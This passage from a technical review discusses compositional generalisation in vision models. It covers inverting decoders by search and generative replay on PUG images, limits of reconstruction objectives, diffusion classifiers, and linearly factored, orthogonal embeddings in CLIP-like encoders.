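It starts from the encoder's guess, much as Kilbertus and colleagues had suggested, but replaces the trial of every possible cause in their Proposition 1 with small adjustments to one candidate. For example, suppose a decoder draws two pixels with brightnesses 2a and a + b. The image is (2, 4), so the correct code is a = 1 and b = 3, but the encoder's guess is (1, 1). One step of plain gradient descent works as follows:

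1. Decode the guess, which gives (2, 2).
2. Compare this with the image. The differences are 0 and 2, so the squared error is 4.
3. Calculate how the error responds to the code. A slight increase in either a or b lowers it at a rate of 4 per unit.
4. Move both factors in that direction. With a step size of 0.1, the new code is (1.4, 1.4).

The new picture is (2.8, 2.8), and the error has fallen to 2.08. This step moved b closer to its true value but a further from its own. Later steps correct this, and after 30 steps both factors are within 0.02 of their true values.

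In the main experiments, the search took 300 to 700 steps per image. It also minimised the uncertainty of the classifier that predicts labels from the code, to keep the search among codes like those the classifier was trained on. Some of the benefit may therefore come from reducing this uncertainty rather than from matching the image.

Generative replay prepares the encoder in advance. It uses the division of the code into slots, each of which should describe one animal or the background:

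1. Encode training images and shuffle their slots, for instance to combine a penguin from one image with a desert from another.
2. Use the decoder to draw the new combination.
3. Keep the decoder fixed and train the encoder to recover the shuffled code from the drawing.

The training loss is the average of ‖z − g(f(z))‖² over shuffled codes z. After training, the encoder processes a new image in a single pass. Kilbertus and colleagues had doubted that feed-forward encoders could do this, because such networks cannot repeatedly generate and test candidate causes. If replay works, the encoder could already represent the inverse and lacked only suitable training images.

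Replay also takes less compute to use. At the reported speeds, its 15,000 training steps take about 43 minutes in total, while 750 steps of search take about five seconds for every image. Both methods rely on the decoder to generate new combinations correctly. If it generated a camel whenever the code specified a penguin in a desert, replay would train the encoder to encode camels as penguins.

### New combinations of animals, backgrounds and textures

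The experiments use PUG, a set of photorealistic computer-generated images. The 43,520 images show 32 kinds of animal in five colours or textures, against ten backgrounds. Brady and colleagues used labels to train supervised encoders to predict the animals and background. They trained unsupervised encoders together with a decoder as VAEs, then fitted a linear classifier to predict the labels from the slots. A penalty discouraged the decoder from using more than one slot for each pixel.

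All the models were almost perfect on familiar combinations. The table shows how encoders trained from scratch did on new ones, before any search or replay.

| New combination | Share of all images withheld | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Animal and background | 74% | Supervised: almost 0%; unsupervised: 7.9% |
| Animal and texture | 37% | 53% to 65% |
| Two kinds of animal | 50% | 96% or more |

A score of almost 0% suggests that the errors are systematic rather than random. If an answer counts as correct only when both the animal and the background are right, a classifier that always answers with a pairing from its training set would score 0%. The supervised encoders may therefore have learned which animals appear with which backgrounds instead of recognising each separately.

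The amount of missing data can't explain the whole pattern, because the test with pairs of animals withheld more images than the test with textures but was much easier. The animals in those pairs never overlap, so each affects its own pixels. The theory predicts that this makes the encoder's task easier, because each output should depend on a separate set of pixels. Montero and colleagues had found a similar difference between factors that affect separate parts of an image and factors that affect the same part.

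Replay raised the unsupervised model's accuracy on new animals and backgrounds from 7.9% to 83.4% without any additional real images, and adding search raised it further. Replay was not possible for textures because one slot describes both the animal and its texture, so shuffling slots cannot produce a blue elephant from a grey elephant and a blue penguin. Search still improved accuracy for every encoder tested. The theory doesn't explain this gain, because a blue elephant is a new value of one slot rather than a new combination of slots, so the decoder isn't guaranteed to be able to draw it.

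Brady and colleagues compared their slot-based Transformer with a convolutional autoencoder with a code of the same size but no slots. The two models had similar accuracy on new backgrounds before search, but search helped the slot-based model much more. This suggests that the benefit of inverting a decoder depends on the decoder's structure, although the models differed in more than their slots.

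### Pretrained encoders and other limits

Pretraining on large collections of images also improved accuracy on new combinations, without search or replay. Encoders pretrained only on ImageNet still performed poorly on new backgrounds, while DINOv2 and especially SigLIP2, both trained on much larger collections, did better. Inverting a decoder is therefore not the only way to succeed. The comparison does not isolate the effect of scale, since the pretrained encoders also differed in architecture and training objective. The web images used to train them may also have included many of the supposedly new combinations, in which case their success would not be compositional generalisation.

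The paper's claim is therefore about data efficiency, or how much data a model needs to recognise new combinations. An earlier version was titled *Generation is Required for Data-Efficient Perception*. The evidence supports the more cautious final version, which turns that title into a question and concludes in its abstract only that generalisation may be substantially easier with a decoder.

One reason for caution is that replay gives the encoder training that the supervised encoders did not get. A programmer could also paste animals from the training images onto other backgrounds and train a supervised encoder on the results. If this worked as well as replay, the advantage would come from having pictures of new combinations of animal and background. A learned decoder would be only one source of these pictures, though a convenient one because, unlike pasting, it does not need outlines of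 the animals.

The scenes are also much simpler than real photographs. Brady and colleagues chose them because a fair test requires knowing every factor in every image. Shadows and reflections are a problem for the theory, as they were for the earlier proofs. The theory also fails when one object completely hides another, because the image no longer determines the code. The decoder in the experiments only approximates the assumed form.

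The 2018 conjecture is therefore only partly justified. If the world resembles the assumed class of generators, researchers can write down a useful constraint more easily for a decoder than for an encoder. This justification does not rely on the analogy with cryptography or on unstable inverses. Without a suitable constraint, a decoder can fail too, as the diffusion models of Jeong and colleagues did on unseen combinations, and inverting such a decoder would not correct the images it generates.

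### The case against reconstruction

A decoder can produce good images from a code that is of little use for recognition. Balestriero and LeCun (2024), in *Learning by Reconstruction Produces Uninformative Features For Perception*, argue that this is the usual outcome of training on reconstruction. Suppose images vary in two independent ways. The brightness of the background has a variance of 100, and a faint pattern that determines the label has a variance of 1. If the code can hold only one number, the autoencoder will store the brightness, because that leaves an average squared error of 1, while storing the pattern would leave an error of 100. The code will then contain no information about the label.

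To test whether photographs are like this, Balestriero and LeCun used principal component analysis to separate the directions in which pixels vary most from those in which they vary least. They then trained classifiers on TinyImageNet photographs filtered to keep only some of these directions. The classifiers reached 45% accuracy with the high-variance directions that account for 90% of the pixel variance, and 55% with the low-variance directions that account for only 20%. The two sets of directions overlap. On images without backgrounds, such as digits, reconstruction and classification needed much the same information.

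A larger code could also hold the faint pattern, but the autoencoder would take a long time to learn it. Balestriero and LeCun found that autoencoders learn the high-variance directions first and the others exponentially more slowly. The reconstructed pictures can therefore look good long before the code is useful for recognition.

Reconstruction error is also a poor guide to whether the code is useful. Balestriero and LeCun trained pairs of autoencoders that differed only in whether the code also had to predict labels. The two could have the same error on training and test images, while accuracy on ten ImageNet classes ranged from 50% to almost 90%. An autoencoder can therefore make the information needed for recognition accessible with almost no increase in reconstruction error, but minimising that error does not ensure that it will.

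This is a problem for search, which minimises the same pixel error. If an animal covers few pixels, the wrong animal on the correct background may match the image almost as well as the correct animal. The diffusion classifiers that Fathi and colleagues tested had a similar bias towards large regions. But in the PUG experiments, a linear classifier could predict the labels of familiar combinations almost perfectly from codes learned by reconstruction, so the problem with pixel error does not explain the failures on new combinations there. It could become important with finer categories and more detailed backgrounds.

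Changing the reconstruction task can also reduce the problem. A masked autoencoder sees only part of an image and has to predict the rest, which it cannot do well by copying brightness alone. For linear models, Balestriero and LeCun prove that adding Gaussian noise to the input does not make the code more useful for classification, whereas masking can. They cite an increase in masked autoencoders' ImageNet accuracy from about 50% without masking to 74% with it. The best mask size depends on the data, and on simple digits most masks made the code less useful.

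*In Pursuit of Pixel Supervision for Visual Pre-training* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2025) introduces Pixio, a masked autoencoder trained on two billion images from the web, and compares it with DINOv3, a leading model that learns without reconstructing pixels. Pixio estimated depth in indoor scenes with less error (0.268 compared with 0.320) and had a higher average score on robot control tasks (78.4 compared with 75.3). The two were about equal at dividing images into labelled regions. Pixio was worse at classifying ImageNet photographs with a linear classifier, though fine-tuning its last block narrowed the gap considerably. DINOv3 had an advantage in that test because repeated ImageNet images made up about a tenth of its training data.

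These results limit Balestriero and LeCun's conclusion to certain tasks and training methods. To predict missing pixels, a model needs the geometry that determines depth, but it may have less need for an object's name. The design of the decoder also affected the encoder. In the original masked autoencoder, the most useful features were in the middle of the encoder, and Yang and colleagues suspect that its later layers were compensating for a decoder that was too small. Increasing the decoder from 8 to 32 blocks raised nearest-neighbour classification accuracy on ImageNet from 35.3% to 55.8%. Pixio's encoder works without the decoder after training, so its success is evidence for learning by reconstruction, not for inverting a decoder at test time.

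### Searching with diffusion models

Other researchers have inverted much larger generators. In *Compositional Scene Understanding through Inverse Generative Modeling*, Wang, Dauwels and Du (2025) search for the inputs to a generative model that best fit a given photograph. To handle images unlike those in training, they build the generator from smaller models that each cover a piece of the scene. They can then infer which objects are present. The PUG experiments use the same strategy of restricting how the generator combines parts and then finding the parts that explain the image.

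Diffusion classifiers do a simpler search, comparing only the captions on a short list. In *Evaluating Compositional Generalisation in VLMs and Diffusion Models*, Pearson, Wray and colleagues (2025) tested whether this helps with new pairs of colour and shape. They fine-tuned a diffusion classifier and two discriminative models, CLIP and ViLT, on rendered objects in eight colours and four shapes, leaving out some pairs. For images of one object, the models chose from all 32 pairs. For images of two objects, they chose from three labels, only one of which described an object in the image.

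| Fine-tuned model | One object, seen pairs | One object, unseen pairs | Two objects, seen pairs | Two objects, unseen pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diffusion classifier | 97.2% | 99.5% | 83.2% | 72.8% |
| CLIP | 95.6% | 91.2% | 90.4% | 80.2% |
| ViLT | 94.7% | 77.2% | 99.9% | 99.3% |

The diffusion classifier was the best model on unseen pairs with one object and the worst with two. Its success with one object is hard to interpret, because before fine-tuning it was already more accurate on the "unseen" pairs (60%) than on the "seen" ones (41%). Its pretraining data probably included many of the "unseen" pairs. In a harder test of spatial relations, where the options included captions with the objects or directions swapped, all three models had difficulty distinguishing left from right.

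A broader comparison, *Diffusion Classifiers Understand Compositionality, but Conditions Apply* (Jeong, Uselis and colleagues, 2025), also gave mixed results. It tested classifiers built from three versions of Stable Diffusion on 33 tasks from ten benchmarks. The newest version, SD3-m, was better than CLIP at judging positions, but the diffusion classifiers were generally worse than CLIP at recognising and counting objects. SD3-m was the best of the three at generating complex scenes, yet its average accuracy as a classifier was lower than the older versions' (39% compared with 43%).

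To find out why, the researchers had each model classify images it had generated. On these images, the versions that generated scenes more accurately also classified them more accurately. On images from other versions, accuracy fell, by up to 38% for SD3-m when it had to recognise two objects. A generator can therefore recognise a combination in its own style of picture and miss it in another style, which is a problem for inversion in general.

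Part of the problem was how the classifier weighted different amounts of noise. When there was very little noise, SD3-m removed it in almost the same way regardless of the caption. With a lot of noise, it produced a picture that matched the caption but not the original. Only the levels in between were useful for comparing captions. When Jeong and colleagues fitted the weights to each task, SD3-m's accuracy rose from 63% to 98% at matching colours to shapes, and from 30% to 42% on one test of spatial relations. They fitted the weights on a small labelled sample from each benchmark, so these gains relied on some labelled examples of the new kind of image.

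## Factor structure in large pretrained vision models

Encoders pretrained on very large image collections recognised many of the new combinations in the PUG images without inverting a decoder. Their training did not require them to separate factors, since CLIP and SigLIP learn to match images with captions, and DINO learns from images alone. If they separate the factors anyway, that could help explain why they generalise.

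### Factors as directions

An embedding is the vector that such an encoder outputs for an image. It is linearly factored if it is a sum of one vector per factor, for example

z(red heart) = u(red) + u(heart)

If an embedding is a sum of one vector per factor, changing a heart to a square moves it by u(square) − u(heart), whatever the colour. *Linear Spaces of Meanings* (Trager, Perera and colleagues, 2023) found that such sums often approximate the embeddings of vision-language models well. It also proved that embeddings factorise linearly and exactly if and only if the factors are conditionally independent under the probabilities the model defines.

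Linear factoring is a weaker property than the coordinate-wise disentanglement that researchers sought with VAEs. The earlier code with the coordinates "shape plus size" and "shape minus size" had a disentanglement score D of 0, but it is linearly factored, because changing the shape always moves it along (1, 1) and changing the size always moves it along (1, −1). These two directions are also at right angles. Rotating a code can change D, but the code stays linearly factored and the angle between the directions stays the same. For models like CLIP, directions matter more than coordinates, because a linear classifier can read any direction as easily as an axis.

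### Why generalisation may require right angles

Uselis, Dittadi and Oh (2026), in *Compositional Generalization Requires Linear, Orthogonal Representations in Vision Embedding Models*, keep the encoder fixed and train linear classifiers on some of the combinations. They set three requirements:

- **Divisibility:** for every combination of labels, the embedding space has a region where the classifiers output it.
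- **Transferability:** classifiers trained on any permitted set of combinations are correct on all combinations.
- **Stability:** the classifiers' probabilities are the same whichever permitted set they learned from.

The theorem covers factors with two values each. It assumes that gradient descent finds the boundary with the widest margin, as it does in the long run with the usual loss. The requirements hold if and only if the embeddings are linearly factored and the directions of different factors are orthogonal.

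With two shapes and two colours, a permitted training set is any three of the four combinations. The proof then works as follows:

1. If blue squares are missing, the red square is the only square in training. The widest-margin boundary for shape lies halfway between it and the nearest point on the line joining the two hearts. We can scale the classifier's score to be +1 at the red square and −1 at that nearest point.
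2. Each embedding is the only example of its shape in one of the four training sets. By stability the classifier is always the same, so both squares score +1 and both hearts score −1. Changing the colour therefore leaves the shape score unchanged. Likewise, changing the shape leaves the colour score unchanged.
3. The line from the red square to its nearest point runs along the classifier's direction. By step 2, this nearest point has to be the red heart. If it lay partway towards the blue heart, moving from it to the red square would make the colour score less blue. But the same movement takes the red heart to its nearest point on the line joining the squares, and nothing on that line is less blue than the red heart.
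4. The step from red heart to red square is therefore fixed by the shape classifier alone, so the step from blue heart to blue square is identical. By step 2, the change in colour is perpendicular to it.

The four embeddings thus form a rectangle. A slanted parallelogram fails because changing the colour also moves the embedding along the shape direction. For example, if the red heart is at (0, 0) and the red square is at (2, 0), changing red to blue adds (0, 1) in the rectangle but (2, 1) in the slanted code.

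| Combination missing from training | Rectangle | Slanted code |
|---|---|---|
| Red heart | Correct | Correct |
| Red square | Correct | Wrong shape and colour |
| Blue heart | Correct | Wrong shape and colour |
| Blue square | Correct | Correct |

When the training data for the slanted code contain no blue hearts, the shape boundary lies at x = 1, halfway between the red heart and the red square. The blue heart is at (2, 1), so the classifier labels it a square. The line x − 2y = 1 would separate all the hearts from all the squares, but the classifier does not learn it from these data.

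Someone who knew the code was linearly factored could still find the blue heart by adding the red heart to the blue square and subtracting the red square. In *Does Data Scaling Lead to Visual Compositional Generalization?* (Uselis, Dittadi and Oh, 2025), the same researchers proved that two combinations per value are enough to learn a correct linear classifier if the embeddings are linearly factored and the vectors for different values are sufficiently independent. The right angles are necessary when ordinary training must succeed from every permitted training set.

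"Requires" in the 2026 title is therefore a strong word. The slanted code generalises from two of its four training sets, which might be enough in practice. The theorem also takes the encoder as given, so it does not explain how an encoder trained without blue hearts would place one at the correct corner.

### How closely pretrained models fit

Uselis and colleagues tested models from the CLIP, SigLIP and DINO families on dSprites, MPI3D and PUG images of animals. They estimated the vector for each value, such as "red", by averaging the centred embeddings of all images with that value. After discarding directions that the classifiers did not use, they measured how much of the embeddings' variation the sums of these vectors explained.

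The R² was between 0.4 and 0.6, compared with 0.12 to 0.42 for a random baseline, and each model was above the baseline on every dataset. The directions of different factors were close to orthogonal, with an average cosine similarity of 0.09 to 0.12 (0 means a right angle), compared with 0.32 for an untrained network. The models therefore have some of the predicted structure, but the sums leave about half of the variation unexplained.

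To relate this to generalisation, the researchers trained linear classifiers on 10% of the combinations and tested them on another 10%. On all three datasets, models with a higher R² were more accurate. However, R² also covers the test combinations, so misplaced embeddings would lower both R² and accuracy. The same applies to Schott and colleagues' correlation between D and accuracy.

### Differences in training data

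Abbasi, Rohban and Soleymani Baghshah (2024), in *Deciphering the Role of Representation Disentanglement*, found a similar pattern among CLIP models using coordinate-wise measures. They combined 140 adjectives with 1,000 nouns and used an image generator to draw the pairs, such as a straw bathtub or a checkered platypus. Removing poor images and pairs found in public training sets left about 60,000 images of 21,000 pairs. Each model had to choose the right pair for each image from all 21,000.

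Models with higher accuracy tended to have more disentangled embeddings, especially for text. The table shows six of the models. To count shared coordinates, the researchers found the 100 most important coordinates for each factor in Shapes3D and checked how many were common across factors. The last column gives the number of coordinates they had to swap between two images before the model recognised the object's new colour.

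| Training data | Image encoder | Accuracy on new pairs | Shared coordinates | Swapped coordinates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LAION | ViT-L/14 | 64.6% | 2 | 40 |
| LAION | ViT-B/32 | 61.1% | 7 | 90 |
| OpenAI's private data | ViT-L/14 | 52.3% | 3 | 5 |
| OpenAI's private data | ViT-B/32 | 47.1% | 6 | 30 |
| CC | ResNet-50 | 26.6% | 15 | 200 |
| YFCC | ResNet-50 | 12.2% | 21 | 250 |

Accuracy depends heavily on the training data. The two ViT-L/14 models have the same architecture and almost the same number of shared coordinates, but their accuracy differs by 12 points. OpenAI's models need far fewer swaps than LAION's, which suggests that OpenAI's are more disentangled, yet they are less accurate. Larger and better training sets could improve both accuracy and disentanglement, and the two would then be correlated across models even if neither affected the other.

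Abbasi and colleagues suggest that captions cause the separation, because language consists of discrete words and CLIP's training passes this structure on to the image encoder. Captions cannot be the only cause, since the DINO models, which learn without text, were also partly linearly factored.

### New to the experimenter or new to the model

A combination that researchers withhold from a classifier may still have appeared in the pretraining data of the encoder beneath it. In the 2026 tests, only the linear classifiers were certain not to have been trained on the test combinations. Dittadi and colleagues drew the same distinction between images new to the predictor and images new to the encoder, but it is much harder to check what is new to an encoder pretrained on web data.

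Abbasi and colleagues dropped any pair whose two words occurred together in a caption from four public collections, and compared the generated images with their nearest matches in those collections. They could not search OpenAI's private data. Captions also omit details, so a search for the words "yellow" and "car" would miss a photograph of a yellow car captioned "my new car", even though an encoder learns about yellow cars from it.

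Wiedemer, Sharma and colleagues (2025), in *Pretraining Frequency Predicts Compositional Generalization of CLIP on Real-World Tasks*, searched each CLIP model's training set to identify test photographs whose objects had all appeared in training but never all together. When the task was to find the image that matches a caption, 17% to 44% of the test examples met this condition, and the models did about as well on these as on the rest.

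A model's performance depended on how often it had seen the individual objects. The researchers used the geometric mean of the two objects' frequencies, so a pair with one object seen a million times and another seen 100 times counts as having a frequency of 10,000. A rare object therefore limits performance even when its partner is common.

These results are good evidence that CLIP can combine familiar objects, but the test is relatively easy because separate objects mostly affect separate parts of an image. An image with three objects also counts as new if the training data included every pair of them but never all three together. Some of the "new" combinations had probably appeared in training, because the search counted an object only if it was both visible and named in the caption.

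### More data or more varied data

Training models from scratch avoids this uncertainty. In 2025, Uselis and colleagues trained ResNet-50s to recognise two properties, such as colour and shape, from a limited set of combinations. With three values per property and one combination per value, accuracy was still 60% to 80% lower on unseen combinations even with four times as many images.

They conclude that more data of the same kind is not enough. But in this experiment each shape had only one colour, so a network could name both from the colour alone, and no number of such images would correct this. A fairer example is their test with two of the three combinations for each value, where accuracy at recognising coloured digits still fell by about 78%.

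Adding combinations to the training data helped much more. With under 10% of them in training, accuracy on the others was no better than chance. With 25% to 75%, accuracy was 60% to 80%. Above 75%, it exceeded 90% on most datasets, and the embeddings became strongly linearly factored, with an R² above 0.8. These figures are biased upwards because the researchers chose the best version of each network by its accuracy on the test combinations. The linear factorisation may be a by-product of seeing more combinations rather than the reason for the higher accuracy.

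A large dataset can still lack many combinations of concepts. For example, most pairs of common adjectives and nouns never occur in LAION-400M, which has 400 million captioned images.

In *When and How Does CLIP Enable Domain and Compositional Generalization?*, Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2025) trained CLIP models on controlled mixtures, of similar size, of photographs and other styles. The table shows the models' accuracy on sketches of classes they had seen in photographs. Except in the last row, they had never seen sketches of those classes.

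| Added to the photographs | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 19.5% |
| Sketches of other classes among the answer options | 19.2% |
| Sketches of classes not among the options | 27.1% |
| Four other styles, no sketches | 30.1% |
| Four other styles, sketches of other classes among the options | 28.1% |
| Four other styles, sketches of classes not among the options | 36.9% |
| Four other styles, sketches including the tested classes | 44.3% |

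Variety in the training data helps, and differences in architecture cannot explain the benefit here. But when the training sketches showed other classes among the answer options, accuracy on the tested classes was lower than with no sketches at all. Kempf and colleagues suspected that the model learned that every sketch belongs to one of the classes it had seen sketched. Using sketches of unrelated classes removes this shortcut, and accuracy rose by about eight points in both settings, though it stayed well below that of a model that had seen sketches of the tested classes. Even models trained on varied data did not generalise to quickdraw images, which are very rough drawings.

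### Tasks that need more than a sum

Recognising colour and shape separately suits a linearly factored embedding, but other tasks do not. Lippl and Stachenfeld (2024), in *When does compositional structure yield compositional generalization?*, study fixed representations in which the similarity of two inputs depends only on how many components they share. A model learns a linear readout of these features. For inputs with two components, they prove that its output on a new combination has to be a sum:

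f(a, b) = f₁(a) + f₂(b)

On training combinations, the model can add a third term for the exact pair, so it can memorise any answer. With more than two components, it can also use smaller combinations that appeared in training.

Suppose A, B and C belong to one group and D, E and F to another, and the model has to judge whether two items belong together. If the pairs below are all new, then

f(A, C) + f(D, F) = f(A, F) + f(D, C)

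because both sides contain the same four terms. If a positive output means "same group", the left side has to be positive and the right side negative, so the model cannot get all four pairs right. No amount of disentanglement in the input changes this.

Models can generalise poorly even when the task is a sum. In one example, a model was trained to add two numbers from −4 to 4, but only on pairs containing a zero. It fitted those pairs perfectly but gave only two thirds of the correct answer on new pairs, such as 3.3 for 3 + 2. It had stored part of what it learned in the third term, which is missing for new pairs. Lippl and Stachenfeld call this a memorisation leak. They found similar shrinkage in convolutional networks, ResNets and vision transformers trained on pairs of images.

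They also found that these networks relied on shortcuts. In one task, a context signal determined which of two features mattered. In its hardest version, the context alone predicted two thirds of the training answers, and the networks did worse than chance on new combinations. Small changes in architecture or training data can decide whether such models succeed, which the researchers suggest may be why studies of disentanglement disagree.

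### Adding separation during training

Judging whether two objects are the same also takes more than adding up their features. Lepori, Tartaglini and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond the Doors of Perception*, fine-tuned vision transformers to decide whether two objects had the same shape and colour. In models pretrained with CLIP or DINOv2, the early layers stored shape and colour in separate linear subspaces, and later layers compared the objects. Replacing the contents of the colour subspace with those from another image could change the answer from "different" to "same" without altering the shape representation.

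The researchers then fine-tuned six models on images in which each shape had only two colours. Models with better separation did better on unseen combinations, but also on familiar ones and on entirely new shapes and colours. This comparison has the same weakness as the CLIP correlations, because it uses six models that differ in their pretraining.

A second experiment is more informative because it changes the training loss but not the data. The table gives the accuracy of transformers trained from scratch. One added loss put shape and colour in separate halves of the representation, and the other made the network process each object before comparing the two.

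| Added loss | Familiar combinations | Unseen combinations |
|---|---|---|
| None | 76.5% | 76.0% |
| Separate shape and colour | 94.6% | 86.1% |
| Compare the objects in stages | 93.9% | 92.3% |

Separating shape and colour improved accuracy by 10 points on unseen combinations but by 18 points on familiar ones, so much of the benefit came from learning the task at all. Processing in stages worked better on unseen combinations, although it did not directly require shape and colour to be separate. In a harder task, which required comparing the relations within two pairs of objects, neither loss alone raised accuracy on unseen combinations above 55%, but using both raised it to 77.4%.

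In *Scalable Evaluation and Neural Models for Compositional Generalization*, Camposampiero, Barbiero and colleagues (2025) separated the factors through the architecture instead. They trained more than 5,000 models on six datasets and varied how many factor values a test image had to share with its closest training image. No model coped with extrapolation, where test images could share no values. On dSprites and Shapes3D, most models were nearly perfect when at least two values had to match, but struggled when the minimum was one. Studies that test "unseen combinations" can therefore reach opposite conclusions just because they require different numbers of shared values.

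Models pretrained on ImageNet generally did worse than those trained from scratch. Pretraining at a larger scale may still help, since ImageNet is far smaller than the datasets used to train CLIP and DINOv2. Using a separate network for each factor helped most. The table compares this approach with an ordinary ResNet-18 and with a version that separates only the first layer.

| Dataset | Ordinary network | Separate first layers | Separate networks |
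|---|---|---|---|
| MPI3D | 41.6% | 54.0% | 70.8% |
| I-RAVEN (visual puzzles) | 11.3% | 66.2% | 76.1% |
| Cars3D | 33.9% | 43.9% | 46.7% |
| CLEVR | 24.7% | 54.3% | 54.0% |

Separate networks need 300% to 600% more parameters, but separate first layers need only 6% to 16% more, so size is unlikely to explain the gains. In both designs, errors in predicting colour do not change the layers reserved for shape. Those layers can still use colour as a clue to shape, however, and Camposampiero and colleagues acknowledge that neither design guarantees disentanglement.
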